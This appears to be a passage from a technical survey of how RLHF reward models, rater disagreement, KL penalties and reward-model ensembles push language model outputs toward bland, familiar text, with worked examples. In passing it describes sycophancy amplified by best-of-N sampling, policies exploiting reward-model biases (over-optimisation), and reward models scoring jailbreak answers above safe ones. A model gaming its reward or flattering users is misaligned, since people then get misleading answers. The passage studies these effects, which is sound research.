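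The HelpSteer result is better evidence for the sign of α than for the amount of sharpening in any actual training run, for two further reasons. First, the regression measures the log-odds of a higher mark on a rating scale, and a reward model trained on direct comparisons may use larger or smaller units. Second, the likelihoods came from pretrained models, whereas the KL penalty usually refers to a model that has since had supervised fine-tuning. The two powers of π_ref combine into a single power only if both come from the same model.

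### Familiarity in the reward model's own scores

Any typicality bias among raters affects training only through the reward model. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They also asked for the best thing and the worst thing. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 in those built on Google's Gemma 2.

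Common English words tended to score higher than rare ones. But positive words are more common in English and are more suitable answers to two of the prompts, so the researchers repeated the analysis, controlling for each word's emotional tone.

| Prompt | Reward models with a significant preference for common words | After controlling for emotional tone |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
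| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Christian and colleagues liken the pattern to the mere-exposure effect. The control removes most of the pattern for "best", so the evidence is strongest for "worst", where a common positive word would be a poor answer. Frequency is also far from the only influence on scores. One reward model's top answers to the "greatest" prompt included "sonder", a word coined in 2012. The test used single tokens, so it provides little evidence about whether a familiar paragraph outscores an unfamiliar one.

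Some reward models also ranked words for minority groups near the bottom, alongside slurs and violent crimes. Christian and colleagues suggest that these groups appeared disproportionately in unsafe or rejected responses in the training data. A policy trained on such scores could learn to avoid a subject altogether, even one the reference policy was likely to mention.

Reward models could also favour familiar text even if the raters have no bias towards it. Developers usually build a reward model by retraining a language model, and the reward model keeps some of the original's leanings. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The same difference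 appeared in the log-probabilities of the original language models.

The researchers then trained reward models from both families on the same comparisons with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then a reward model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two. If log-probabilities affect the scores, a reward model could have a positive α even when its raters have none. But the experiment tracked words associated with particular values, not common words in general, so it shows a way this could happen but not how large the effect is.

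Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for a related effect in full responses. Using 4,800 responses, they tested whether five reward models gave higher scores to text to which one language model assigned a higher likelihood than other language models did. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, or roughly 1% of the variation in how the reward models ranked responses. For individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in size, some positive and some negative. The measure subtracts the likelihood that the language models have in common, so it captures a particular model's style more than general familiarity. The mixed signs therefore show that a reward model can evidently favour one recognisable style and penalise another.

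Some evidence points against a strong, general preference for predictable text. In the main part of their study, Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning to direct preference optimisation, which trains on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They had the model from each stage write stories and judge 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

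The trained models wrote more predictable stories. Surprisal per token, measured with a pretrained model from the other family, was 7 to 9% lower for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25% lower for Zephyr. Nearly all of this change came with supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. When the trained models judged which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point on the central estimates, although the data could not rule out growth of about five points for the pairs that differed most. This shows that training on preferences can leave a model's judgements of stories almost as neutral about predictability as they were before, but the finding does not carry over directly to reward models because the judges were general language models.

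### Vague answers win, hedged answers lose

Bland text is often vague as well as familiar. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested vagueness along with length, list formatting, jargon and flattery. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to each of 100 queries to exaggerate that feature. The result was then rewritten without the feature, so that both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. Three people compared each pair, and the study compared their majority choice with the scores of four reward models.

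A vague answer in this test made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. An answer about the benefits of exercise, for instance, might mention weight, health and well-being without explaining how exercise affects any of them. The reward models' scores went against the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs, usually by favouring the vague version. Jargon produced a similar rate of disagreement. List formatting produced less, because both the reward models and people favoured lists.

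Averaged over the five features, the presence of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The reward models therefore favoured exaggerated features that people, on average, mildly disliked. This points to a different source of the problem from the one Zhang and colleagues propose. In their account, raters prefer typical text, and even a perfect reward model would learn that preference.

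Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect that reward models magnify small imbalances in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. When the reward models were trained further on pairs in which the exaggerated version always lost, the disagreement over vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points and scores on a standard benchmark barely changed. The reward models had thus learned to favour vagueness, and further training could largely remove that preference.

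In tests, reward models have scored hedged answers lower than plain ones, even though hedging also avoids commitment. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score different ways of introducing an answer to questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?" Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones averaged −1.86. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a plain statement that scored 5.9 points above a hedged one would win more than 99% of comparisons.

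The human data used to train that reward model showed only a slight preference against hedging. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. As with jargon, the imbalance was much larger in the reward model's scores than in the raters' choices.

The OpenAssistant model is old for the field, but newer reward models behave similarly. Fein and colleagues retested it alongside four newer ones, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to questions on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. All five models scored a direct wrong answer above the same wrong answer with the hedge. When they attached the hedge to the correct answer instead, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

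These reward models therefore favour safe text that makes broad claims without hedging. Hedging can still become common if the labelling instructions ask for it, as may have happened with InstructGPT. Single-word answers may be another exception, since Christian and colleagues found that "depends" scored well as an answer to questions about both the best and the worst thing ever.

Biases about style can also reverse when developers try to correct them. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the models chose the padded version of an answer 60.1% of the time. Fein and colleagues lengthened correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The OpenAssistant model then picked them over wrong answers more often, but several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a length bias, picked them less often. Reward models therefore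 do not reliably favour long-winded answers.

### When a higher score makes a trait more common

We can't predict how much the policy will change from a preference in the scores alone. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a rule for the change in any trait. They developed it to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the same algebra applies to blandness.

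Let g(y) measure the trait, for example 1 for a bland response and 0 for any other. With β as the weight on the KL penalty (Shapira and colleagues use the symbol for its inverse), the average of g under the optimal policy is the reference's average of g × exp(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the reference's own average of g gives

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is over the reference policy's responses. The trait becomes more common if responses that have it tend to have larger values of exp(r/β). Typicality bias is a special case. If true utility ties and α is positive, likelier responses always have larger values of exp(r/β), so the average log-probability under the reference must rise.

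For a trait that is either present or absent, the rule becomes

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the trait's share under the reference, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among responses with the trait, and m₀ is the average among those without it. Suppose 60% of the reference's answers are bland, bland answers score 0.5, distinctive answers score 0, and β is 0.5. Then m₁ is e, or 2.72, m₀ is 1, and Z is 0.6 × 2.72 + 0.4 × 1, or 2.03. The bland share rises by 0.24 × 1.72 / 2.03, or about 0.20, from 60% to 80%.

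With that lead a bland answer wins only 62% of comparisons, yet the share of distinctive answers halves, from 40% to 20%.

When β is large compared with the differences in score, the direction of change depends only on whether responses with the trait have the higher average score. When β is small, responses with exceptionally high scores matter more, because exp(r/β) grows quickly with r. Shapira and colleagues warn that a few very high scores can then reverse the direction. For example, suppose the distinctive answers still average 0, but 5% of them are brilliant and score 2, while the rest score about −0.1.

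| β | Bland share if all distinctive answers score 0 | Bland share if 5% of them score 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | less than 0.001% |

The bland answers score 0.5 points higher on average in both columns. In the second, their share falls at β = 0.5 and is almost zero at β = 0.1, because the optimum moves to the brilliant 2% of the reference's answers. A reward model that gives high scores to outstanding unusual work can therefore make the policy less bland, even if it scores most unusual work low. The first column applies if the reward model gives all unusual work cautious scores.

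The same issue arises when people compare responses. Shapira and colleagues show that if the Bradley–Terry model fits raters' choices, the average score gap between responses with and without a trait equals the average log-odds that raters choose the response with the trait. That average can be negative even if responses with the trait win most comparisons. Suppose bland answers beat nine-tenths of distinctive answers 62% of the time, but beat the remaining tenth only 1% of the time. Bland answers then win 56% of comparisons overall, but their average score is slightly lower than that of distinctive answers.

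Shapira and colleagues tested whether optimising for reward increases or decreases sycophancy. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on 30 to 40% of the questions. They then used best-of-N sampling, which draws several new responses to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. As the theory predicts, drawing more responses increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement had scored higher and decreased it on the others.

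Evidence from best-of-N sampling supports the general account but does not directly test the KL-penalised formula, because best-of-N has its own version of the covariance rule. Predicting blandness in a similar way would require scores for many bland and distinctive answers to the same prompt, including the rare highest-scoring ones. The rate at which vague answers beat specific ones in pairs is not enough, because it does not measure how much higher the winners scored.

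## How disagreement among raters favours the answer few object to

A reward model can score bland text highly even if no rater likes it best. Raters have different tastes, and the reward model combines them into a single score for each response. An answer that nearly every rater finds acceptable can then outscore answers that some raters love.

### Preference learning as a vote

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. Its example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of the chatbot's customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Responses that mention the grant therefore lose most comparisons,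 and training makes them rarer. A minority of users then miss information they need so that the rest can avoid a small inconvenience.

The paper proves that under hidden context a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count here is its average chance of beating another answer, taken over all raters and all opponents. The reason lies in how the scores fit the data. At the best fit, the wins that the scores predict for each answer a match the wins it actually gets:

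Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a beats b)

Both sums run over every other answer b. Raising the score of a raises the left side, so an answer that wins more often on average must have a higher score.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a finite set of answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. It also adds a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists. Real training differs from this most obviously in that developers usually sample the pairs from a language model. If both answers are independent samples, the same argument holds with each opposing answer weighted by how often the model produces it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes another difference, which is that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model has a vast space of possible outputs and keeps changing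 as developers collect data.

### Ten tastes and one second choice

Suppose ten equally large groups of raters compare eleven answers to a prompt. Each group loves a different distinctive answer, ranks the same bland answer second, and is indifferent among the other nine. The bland answer wins 90% of its comparisons with each distinctive answer, because nine of the ten groups prefer it. Any two distinctive answers each win half of their comparisons, because each has one group's support and the other eight groups split evenly. Bradley–Terry scores fit these results exactly if every distinctive answer scores 0 and the bland one scores ln 9, or about 2.2.

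If all eleven answers are equally likely under the reference policy, the bland answer's share at the optimum is 9^(1/β) / (9^(1/β) + 10).

| β | Bland answer | Each distinctive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 47% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 1.1% |
| 0.25 | 99.8% | 0.015% |

The bland answer comes to dominate the model's output even though every group prefers a different answer. The example includes no typicality bias, no error in the reward model and no imbalance in the reference model.

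The result depends on the number of groups. With n groups, a fraction (n − 1)/n of raters prefer the bland answer to any given distinctive one, which gives the bland answer a lead of ln(n − 1). With two groups the lead is zero, and all three answers keep their reference probabilities at every β. With three groups the lead is 0.69, which at β = 0.1 is enough to give the bland answer a probability of 99.7%.

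The groups must also agree on the bland answer as their second choice. If each group were indifferent between the bland answer and the other groups' favourites, no group would prefer the bland answer to any other, and it would lose 55% of its comparisons. Disagreement therefore helps bland text only when raters have many different favourites and most of them mildly prefer the bland answer to other raters' favourites.

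In the ten-group example, the bland answer also wins every head-to-head vote, so a simple majority rule would choose it too. But *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that the Borda count can reject an option that beats every other head to head. Suppose 60% of raters rank a daring answer first, a safe one second and a poor one last, while the other 40% rank the safe answer first, the poor one second and the daring one last. The daring answer wins both of its head-to-head votes, but the safe answer wins the Borda count.

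| Answer | Against daring | Against safe | Against poor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daring | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Safe | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Poor | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer the daring answer to either alternative, but the safe answer has a higher average win rate because nobody ranks it last. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these win rates scores the safe answer about 0.3 points higher than the daring one. If the two are equally likely under the reference model, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 produces the safe answer about 21 times as often as the daring one.

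Whether the safe answer outscores the daring one depends on how developers record the votes. If several people judge each pair and the developers keep only the majority's choice, the daring answer wins every recorded comparison and gets the top score. If each pair has one rater, as most of the InstructGPT comparisons did, the individual votes stay in the data and the safe answer gets the top score.

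### Why strong feelings count for little

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count is also an average of percentiles. Each rater contributes the answer's percentile in their own ranking of all the answers. Because percentiles record only rank, a top-ranked answer that changes someone's life contributes no more than one that narrowly beats the alternatives.

In the ten-group example, suppose each group values its favourite at 20, the bland answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The average value of a distinctive answer is 2, twice the bland answer's. If each group instead values its favourite at 5, that average falls to 0.5, half the bland answer's. Raters make identical choices in both cases, so the reward model learns identical scores. The paper proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, however many there are.

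The two rankings agree if disagreement among raters is random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every answer. But *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined repeated human ratings of the same material and found that they often form clusters or opposing camps. The noise in ratings of a divisive joke differs from the noise for a joke that everyone rates as passable, so the two rankings may not agree on this comparison, which matters most for blandness.

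Giving little weight to strong feelings can be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Combining conflicting judgements does not always favour caution either. The same researchers trained reward models on a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of prompts. The figure was 52.4% for a model trained only on helpfulness and 25.1% for one trained on both. Adding the helpfulness comparisons made the reward model much less cautious because the harmful answers were often helpful.

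### When the votes cancel out

Disagreement among raters can help a bland answer even without giving it a higher score. If opposing tastes cancel out, the scores nearly tie, and the reference's odds largely determine which answer the policy gives. In the earlier example, the reference favours a bland answer over a distinctive one by 10 to 1. For the two to become equally likely, 56% of raters must prefer the distinctive answer at β = 0.1, and 91% at β = 1. If 52% prefer it, the policy at β = 0.1 still gives the bland answer 82% of the time.

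Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe this as a bias that training inherits from the reference model. They take the raters' odds as the target. At β = 1, the optimal policy matches those odds only if the reference model gives both answers the same probability. If 70% of people prefer apples to oranges and the reference model favours apples by 4 to 1, the policy will choose apples 90% of the time. The distortion remains even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly, and using forward KL or any other f-divergence does not remove it.

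Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the policy gives virtually no weight to minority preferences. The same arithmetic can also produce a policy that goes against the majority. If the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to give one answer as another, and 90% of raters prefer the second, the policy at β = 1 is still 111 times as likely to give the first.

One experiment tested whether a reference model gives one response much more probability than another. It generated two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta, and compared the probabilities that the reference model gave them. In most pairs, one response had nearly all of the combined probability. The reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly.

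They also used KL divergence to measure the mismatch between the trained policy and the reward model within each pair. Under the standard penalty it was 1.53 at β = 0.1, 1.98 at β = 0.5 and 2.23 at β = 1. If the policy were certain of one response in every pair and the reward model were indifferent, the divergence would be only 0.69, so the policy must have strongly favoured the lower-scoring response in at least some pairs. The increase with β is consistent with the reference model influencing the policy, but the three figures are not strictly comparable because the researchers also divided the scores by β before calculating the reward model's preferences.

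These measurements are weaker evidence about minority views. Xiao and colleagues suspect that much of the imbalance comes from length, since a response generally becomes less probable with every token. Whether a view survives depends on the total probability of all the responses that express it, which comparing two responses at a time does not reveal.

### How a majority becomes a near-certainty

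When raters clearly favour one answer, a small β exaggerates that preference, because the optimal policy raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) calculate that if 80% prefer one answer and the reference is neutral, the policy at β = 0.1 produces that answer 99.9999% of the time. They also imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. If the scores reproduced those shares exactly, the policy at the same β would choose the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time.

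Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, because a single coefficient, β, weights both its bonus for variety and its bonus for text that is likely under the reference model. A developer who wants to preserve the raters' odds has to set β to 1, but then the distinctive answer from the earlier example needs the support of 91% of raters to become as likely as the alternative. Lowering β lets the raters' preferences outweigh the reference model, but it also exaggerates every majority.

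The diagnosis is right about this problem but overstates the penalty's role in it. Xiao and colleagues point out that with no penalty, the model would give all of its probability to an answer preferred by only 51% of raters.

Slocum and colleagues also extend their argument to synonyms, claiming that the optimal policy will use one of two words nearly all the time even if a person has no strong preference between them. This holds for slight preferences if β is small enough. A 55% preference becomes 88% at β = 0.1 and a near-certainty at β = 0.01. If the preference is exactly even, however, the policy keeps the reference model's odds.

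Amplifying the majority's preference makes text bland only if the majority prefers bland text. If 60% of raters prefer a crude joke to an equally likely clean one, the policy at β = 0.1 nearly always produces the crude one.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions where cultural values such as individualism and collectivism lead to different answers. When a question did not specify a perspective, the models increasingly chose the side they had been trained towards, including on topics absent from training. This happened with both supervised fine-tuning and KL-penalised training, so models can develop a narrow default without a KL penalty or a reward model.

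### Reward models on divided opinion

The argument about near-ties depends on the reward model giving similar scores to answers that divide raters. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) checked this assumption using the individual judgements behind two preference datasets. Raters disagreed about the better response in 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and in 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. These figures exclude pairs on which every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference.

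Most of the disagreements were about things other than offence, such as length. The researchers classified a sample by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while disagreement over whether to comply or refuse appeared in only 5% and 4%. When raters differ over length or format, the answer few object to may be one of medium length with moderate formatting.

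Reward models were about as decisive on the pairs that divided raters as on those where raters agreed. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a large public reward model, was also decisive on MultiPref pairs that most raters called a tie. It gave the response it scored higher an average 76% chance of winning on these pairs, compared with 84% on pairs with a clear winner. This figure cannot fall below 50%, because it is always for the higher-scoring response, but a perfect model would be near 50% on the ties.

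At β = 0.1, a predicted win rate of 76% for one response over another multiplies the reference model's odds of that response over the other by about 100,000. In practice, the reference model may therefore determine the outcome less often than the theory implies when raters disagree. The reward model may instead score one response higher, and training will amplify that preference whether or not the response is bland.

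Some developers make this worse by training on the majority's choice for each pair, which treats a 3-to-1 split the same as a unanimous vote. In experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, training on every individual judgement lowered the predicted win rates, but the reward models still did not distinguish pairs on which raters disagreed from pairs on which they agreed.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a metaphor or a motto, and had 25 people rate every response. They compared the average ratings with the scores of six leading reward models. The correlation was lower among responses that divided the raters, and also among responses of similar quality.

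Part of the second drop is expected on statistical grounds alone, because responses of similar quality have similar average ratings, so noise hides more of any real relationship. The finding still shows that the scores are a poor guide to choosing among good answers to an open-ended prompt, where variety matters most. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the paper's evidence that language models produce very similar responses, but the three results they re-examine do not include the reward-model tests.

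The choice of raters also matters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared expert and crowd judgements in a subset of MultiPref and found that the two groups' majorities picked opposite winners in 9.2% of comparisons. Both groups still ranked the six language models in the same order. A developer who looked only at the rankings would miss the disagreement, but a policy could learn different answers depending on which group's scores it was trained on.

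### Raters who disagree with themselves

Some apparent differences in taste come from individual raters being inconsistent. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared ratings that the same person gave to very similar items. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 19.9% of such pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 35.7% of pairs differed by that much. Some of the PluriHarms pairs deserved different ratings, but among those the researchers judged equivalent in meaning, 29% still differed by more than 15 points.

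One rater scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a chatbot's neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that this answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. If so, even one person may not have a settled view of whether a cautious answer is good.

Random inconsistency in raters' judgements pulls win rates towards 50%, which gives the reference model more influence. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a distinctive answer that is a tenth as likely as a bland one under the reference model. At β = 0.1, the policy produces the distinctive answer about 6 times as often as the bland one. If half of all the judgements were random, the distinctive answer's recorded win rate would fall to 55%, and the policy would produce the bland answer 1.3 times as often as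 the distinctive one.

The inconsistency in PluriHarms was partly systematic, however. The more consistent raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent ones changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent raters therefore made the combined judgement more permissive, which would make a policy trained on it less cautious.

### The case for a compromise

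The bland answer in the ten-group example could be the right one to give. Without information about a user's taste, a model has a one-in-ten chance of picking that user's favourite. If other people's favourites are worth nothing to the user, the bland answer is better on average whenever it is worth more than a tenth as much as the user's favourite.

Favouring the majority makes sense when disagreement comes from mistakes, because it can remove noise, much as a majority vote does. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their experiments, overweighting the majority somewhat gave better results than matching the raters' proportions exactly.

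The defence is weaker when the user can ask again. Someone who asks for five coffee jokes and gets the bland one every time never sees their favourite, whereas five different distinctive jokes would include it half the time. A compromise also misleads a user who wants to know how opinion is divided. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, which would need a different menu if its customers were split 90–10 than if they were split 20–80.

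It also matters whether the user can override the default. Dierking and colleagues accept that a narrow default can be useful when the model lacks information about the user. Their example is an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products but switches once it learns that the user is vegan. But in their experiments, the training that narrowed the default also made models worse at taking the opposite perspective when told to, and the decline was greater with a weaker KL penalty. Most failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested perspective.

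## Uncertain reward scores and training methods that avoid risk

Even if every rater agreed, some of a reward model's scores would be less reliable than others. Its training data contain many comparisons between ordinary answers and few that involve unusual ones, so its scores for unusual text are more likely to be wrong. A training method that avoided text with unreliable scores would therefore tend to avoid unusual text. The standard objective does not take reliability into account, but several modified versions do.

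### One number per response

Suppose several reward models, trained with different random seeds, score two answers to the same prompt. Both answers average 1.0, but the standard deviation across the models is 0.1 for the familiar answer and 0.8 for the unfamiliar one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparing an answer n times with another whose score is known and similar gives a standard error of about 2/√n. Standard errors as large as these deviations would come from roughly 400 comparisons for the familiar answer and 6 for the unfamiliar one.

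The standard objective is risk-neutral. It uses only a point estimate of each score, so if that estimate is the average, the spread of possible scores has no effect. Two answers with the same average score that are equally likely under the reference model stay equally likely at every β, even if one score is more uncertain.

Most developers train only one reward model, so the policy receives a single, possibly mistaken score instead of the average. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that an error in the score multiplies a response's weight in the optimal policy by exp(error/β). At β = 0.5, overrating a response by 0.8 points multiplies its weight by about 5, and underrating it by the same amount divides its weight by about 5.

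These errors do not cancel out over many answers. If the reward model overrates half of the unfamiliar answers by 0.8 and underrates the other half by the same amount, their total weight rises by a factor of 2.6. Errors of 0.1 in the scores of familiar answers raise their total weight by only 2%. If the two groups were equally likely before training, the unfamiliar group ends up about 2.5 times as likely as the familiar one, and 96% of its probability is on the overrated answers. Independent errors therefore make ordinary KL-penalised training favour unfamiliar text, but they do not make that text better.

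### An imagined adversary

One interpretation of the KL penalty makes it look more cautious. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, treat penalised training as a game against an imagined opponent who alters the scores. With β as the weight on the penalty (they use the symbol for its inverse), the objective equals

the minimum over Δ of Σ π(y) (r(y) − Δ(y)), subject to Σ π_ref(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1

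The adversary subtracts Δ(y) from each score. The constraint limits these cuts, and the adversary can make larger ones only by raising other scores. The choice that lowers the policy's average score most is Δ(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which averages to β times the KL divergence over the policy's samples. Split token by token, these cuts are the same as the per-token KL penalties.

A KL-penalised policy is therefore the best reply to an adversary that cuts reward scores without regard to how uncertain they are. The limits on the adversary's cuts depend only on β and the reference policy, so the two answers with deviations of 0.1 and 0.8 receive the same cut. At the optimum, every response has the same score after the cuts. Responses that started with equal scores must then have received equal cuts, and their odds relative to each other stay the same as under the reference policy.

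The adversary can lower the reward for a rare response more than the reward for a common one. This is the same effect as the larger KL penalty for settling on rare text, so it adds no further incentive to produce safe text.

The game guarantees that, for any altered scores within the constraint, the policy's expected reward is at least the value of its original objective. But at β = 0.1 the constraint excludes a one-point cut to the scores of any group of responses that makes up more than about 1/22,000 of the reference's output. A reward model that overrates vague answers by a full point makes an error far outside the guarantee. A larger β covers larger errors but, as Brekelmans and colleagues note, lowers the guaranteed value.

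### Subtracting disagreement

A developer can account for uncertain scores by training an ensemble of reward models and lowering a response's score when the models disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus c times the variance. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also tried the mean minus one standard deviation. The table applies these rules to the two answers above, assuming both are equally likely under the reference model. For the minimum, it uses the average value of the lowest of five normally distributed scores.

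| Rule | Familiar answer | Unfamiliar answer | Odds for the familiar answer, β = 0.5 | Odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.995 | 0.68 | 1.9 to 1 | 23 to 1 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4 to 1 | 1,100 to 1 |
| Minimum of five | 0.88 | 0.07 | 5 to 1 | 3,400 to 1 |

At β = 0.5, subtracting one standard deviation changes even odds to about 4 to 1 in favour of the familiar answer. If the reference model already favoured that answer by 10 to 1, the odds would become about 40 to 1.

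Coste and colleagues tested their rules with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and ensembles of five small reward models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the training labels and served as the gold reward, the stand-in for true quality. With best-of-N sampling, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% over single reward models, and by up to about 75% when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels.

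They also used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual RLHF algorithm. With flipped labels, a single reward model needed a KL penalty weight of β = 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, which significantly reduced the gold reward. Using the lowest of the reward models' scores, or penalising the variance between them, prevented over-optimisation at β = 0.01 with no notable loss. Disagreement among the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised their mean score, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty of c = 0.1. The policy had evidently learned to avoid responses on which the reward models disagreed.

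An ensemble permits a weaker KL penalty, which also affects whether this makes text blander. Suppose the reference model favours the familiar answer by 10 to 1. With one reward model at β = 0.2, the unfamiliar answer needs a reward lead of 0.46 points to become equally likely. With an ensemble that uses the variance penalty at c = 0.1 and β = 0.01, it needs a lead of only 0.09. With an ensemble that uses the minimum score at the same β, it needs 0.84. A cautious ensemble can therefore make it easier or harder for an unusual answer to succeed.

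### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found less benefit from caution itself. They used human preference data and pretrained five reward models from scratch, so that the models differed in more than their final training. On a summarisation task, best-of-N sampling with the mean score of these five models beat the supervised model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five reward models that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. The rule for combining the scores made little difference. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum did worse than the alternatives overall.

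Taking the minimum is also a problem because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. One reward model may score every response to a prompt lower than the others do, in which case the minimum is always that model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

A more serious failure occurs when all the reward models make the same mistake. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After the policy was trained against the ensemble's mean score, about half of its answers contained lists. In a summarisation task that rewarded factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble showed the same tendency, so subtracting their disagreement from the reward would have done little to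 stop it.

Averaging more reward models does not solve this. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the policy's true reward approaches what training on the models' average score would give, and that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models. If that average is biased, the policy converges on the biased result. Shared pretraining is a likely source of such bias, given the earlier finding that reward models built on the same language model inherit its leanings.

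Disagreement between reward models is also an unreliable measure of how unfamiliar an answer is. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A very strange answer could then have a small standard deviation in its scores and avoid the penalty. A formulaic answer that every reward model overrates would have a high mean score and a small standard deviation.

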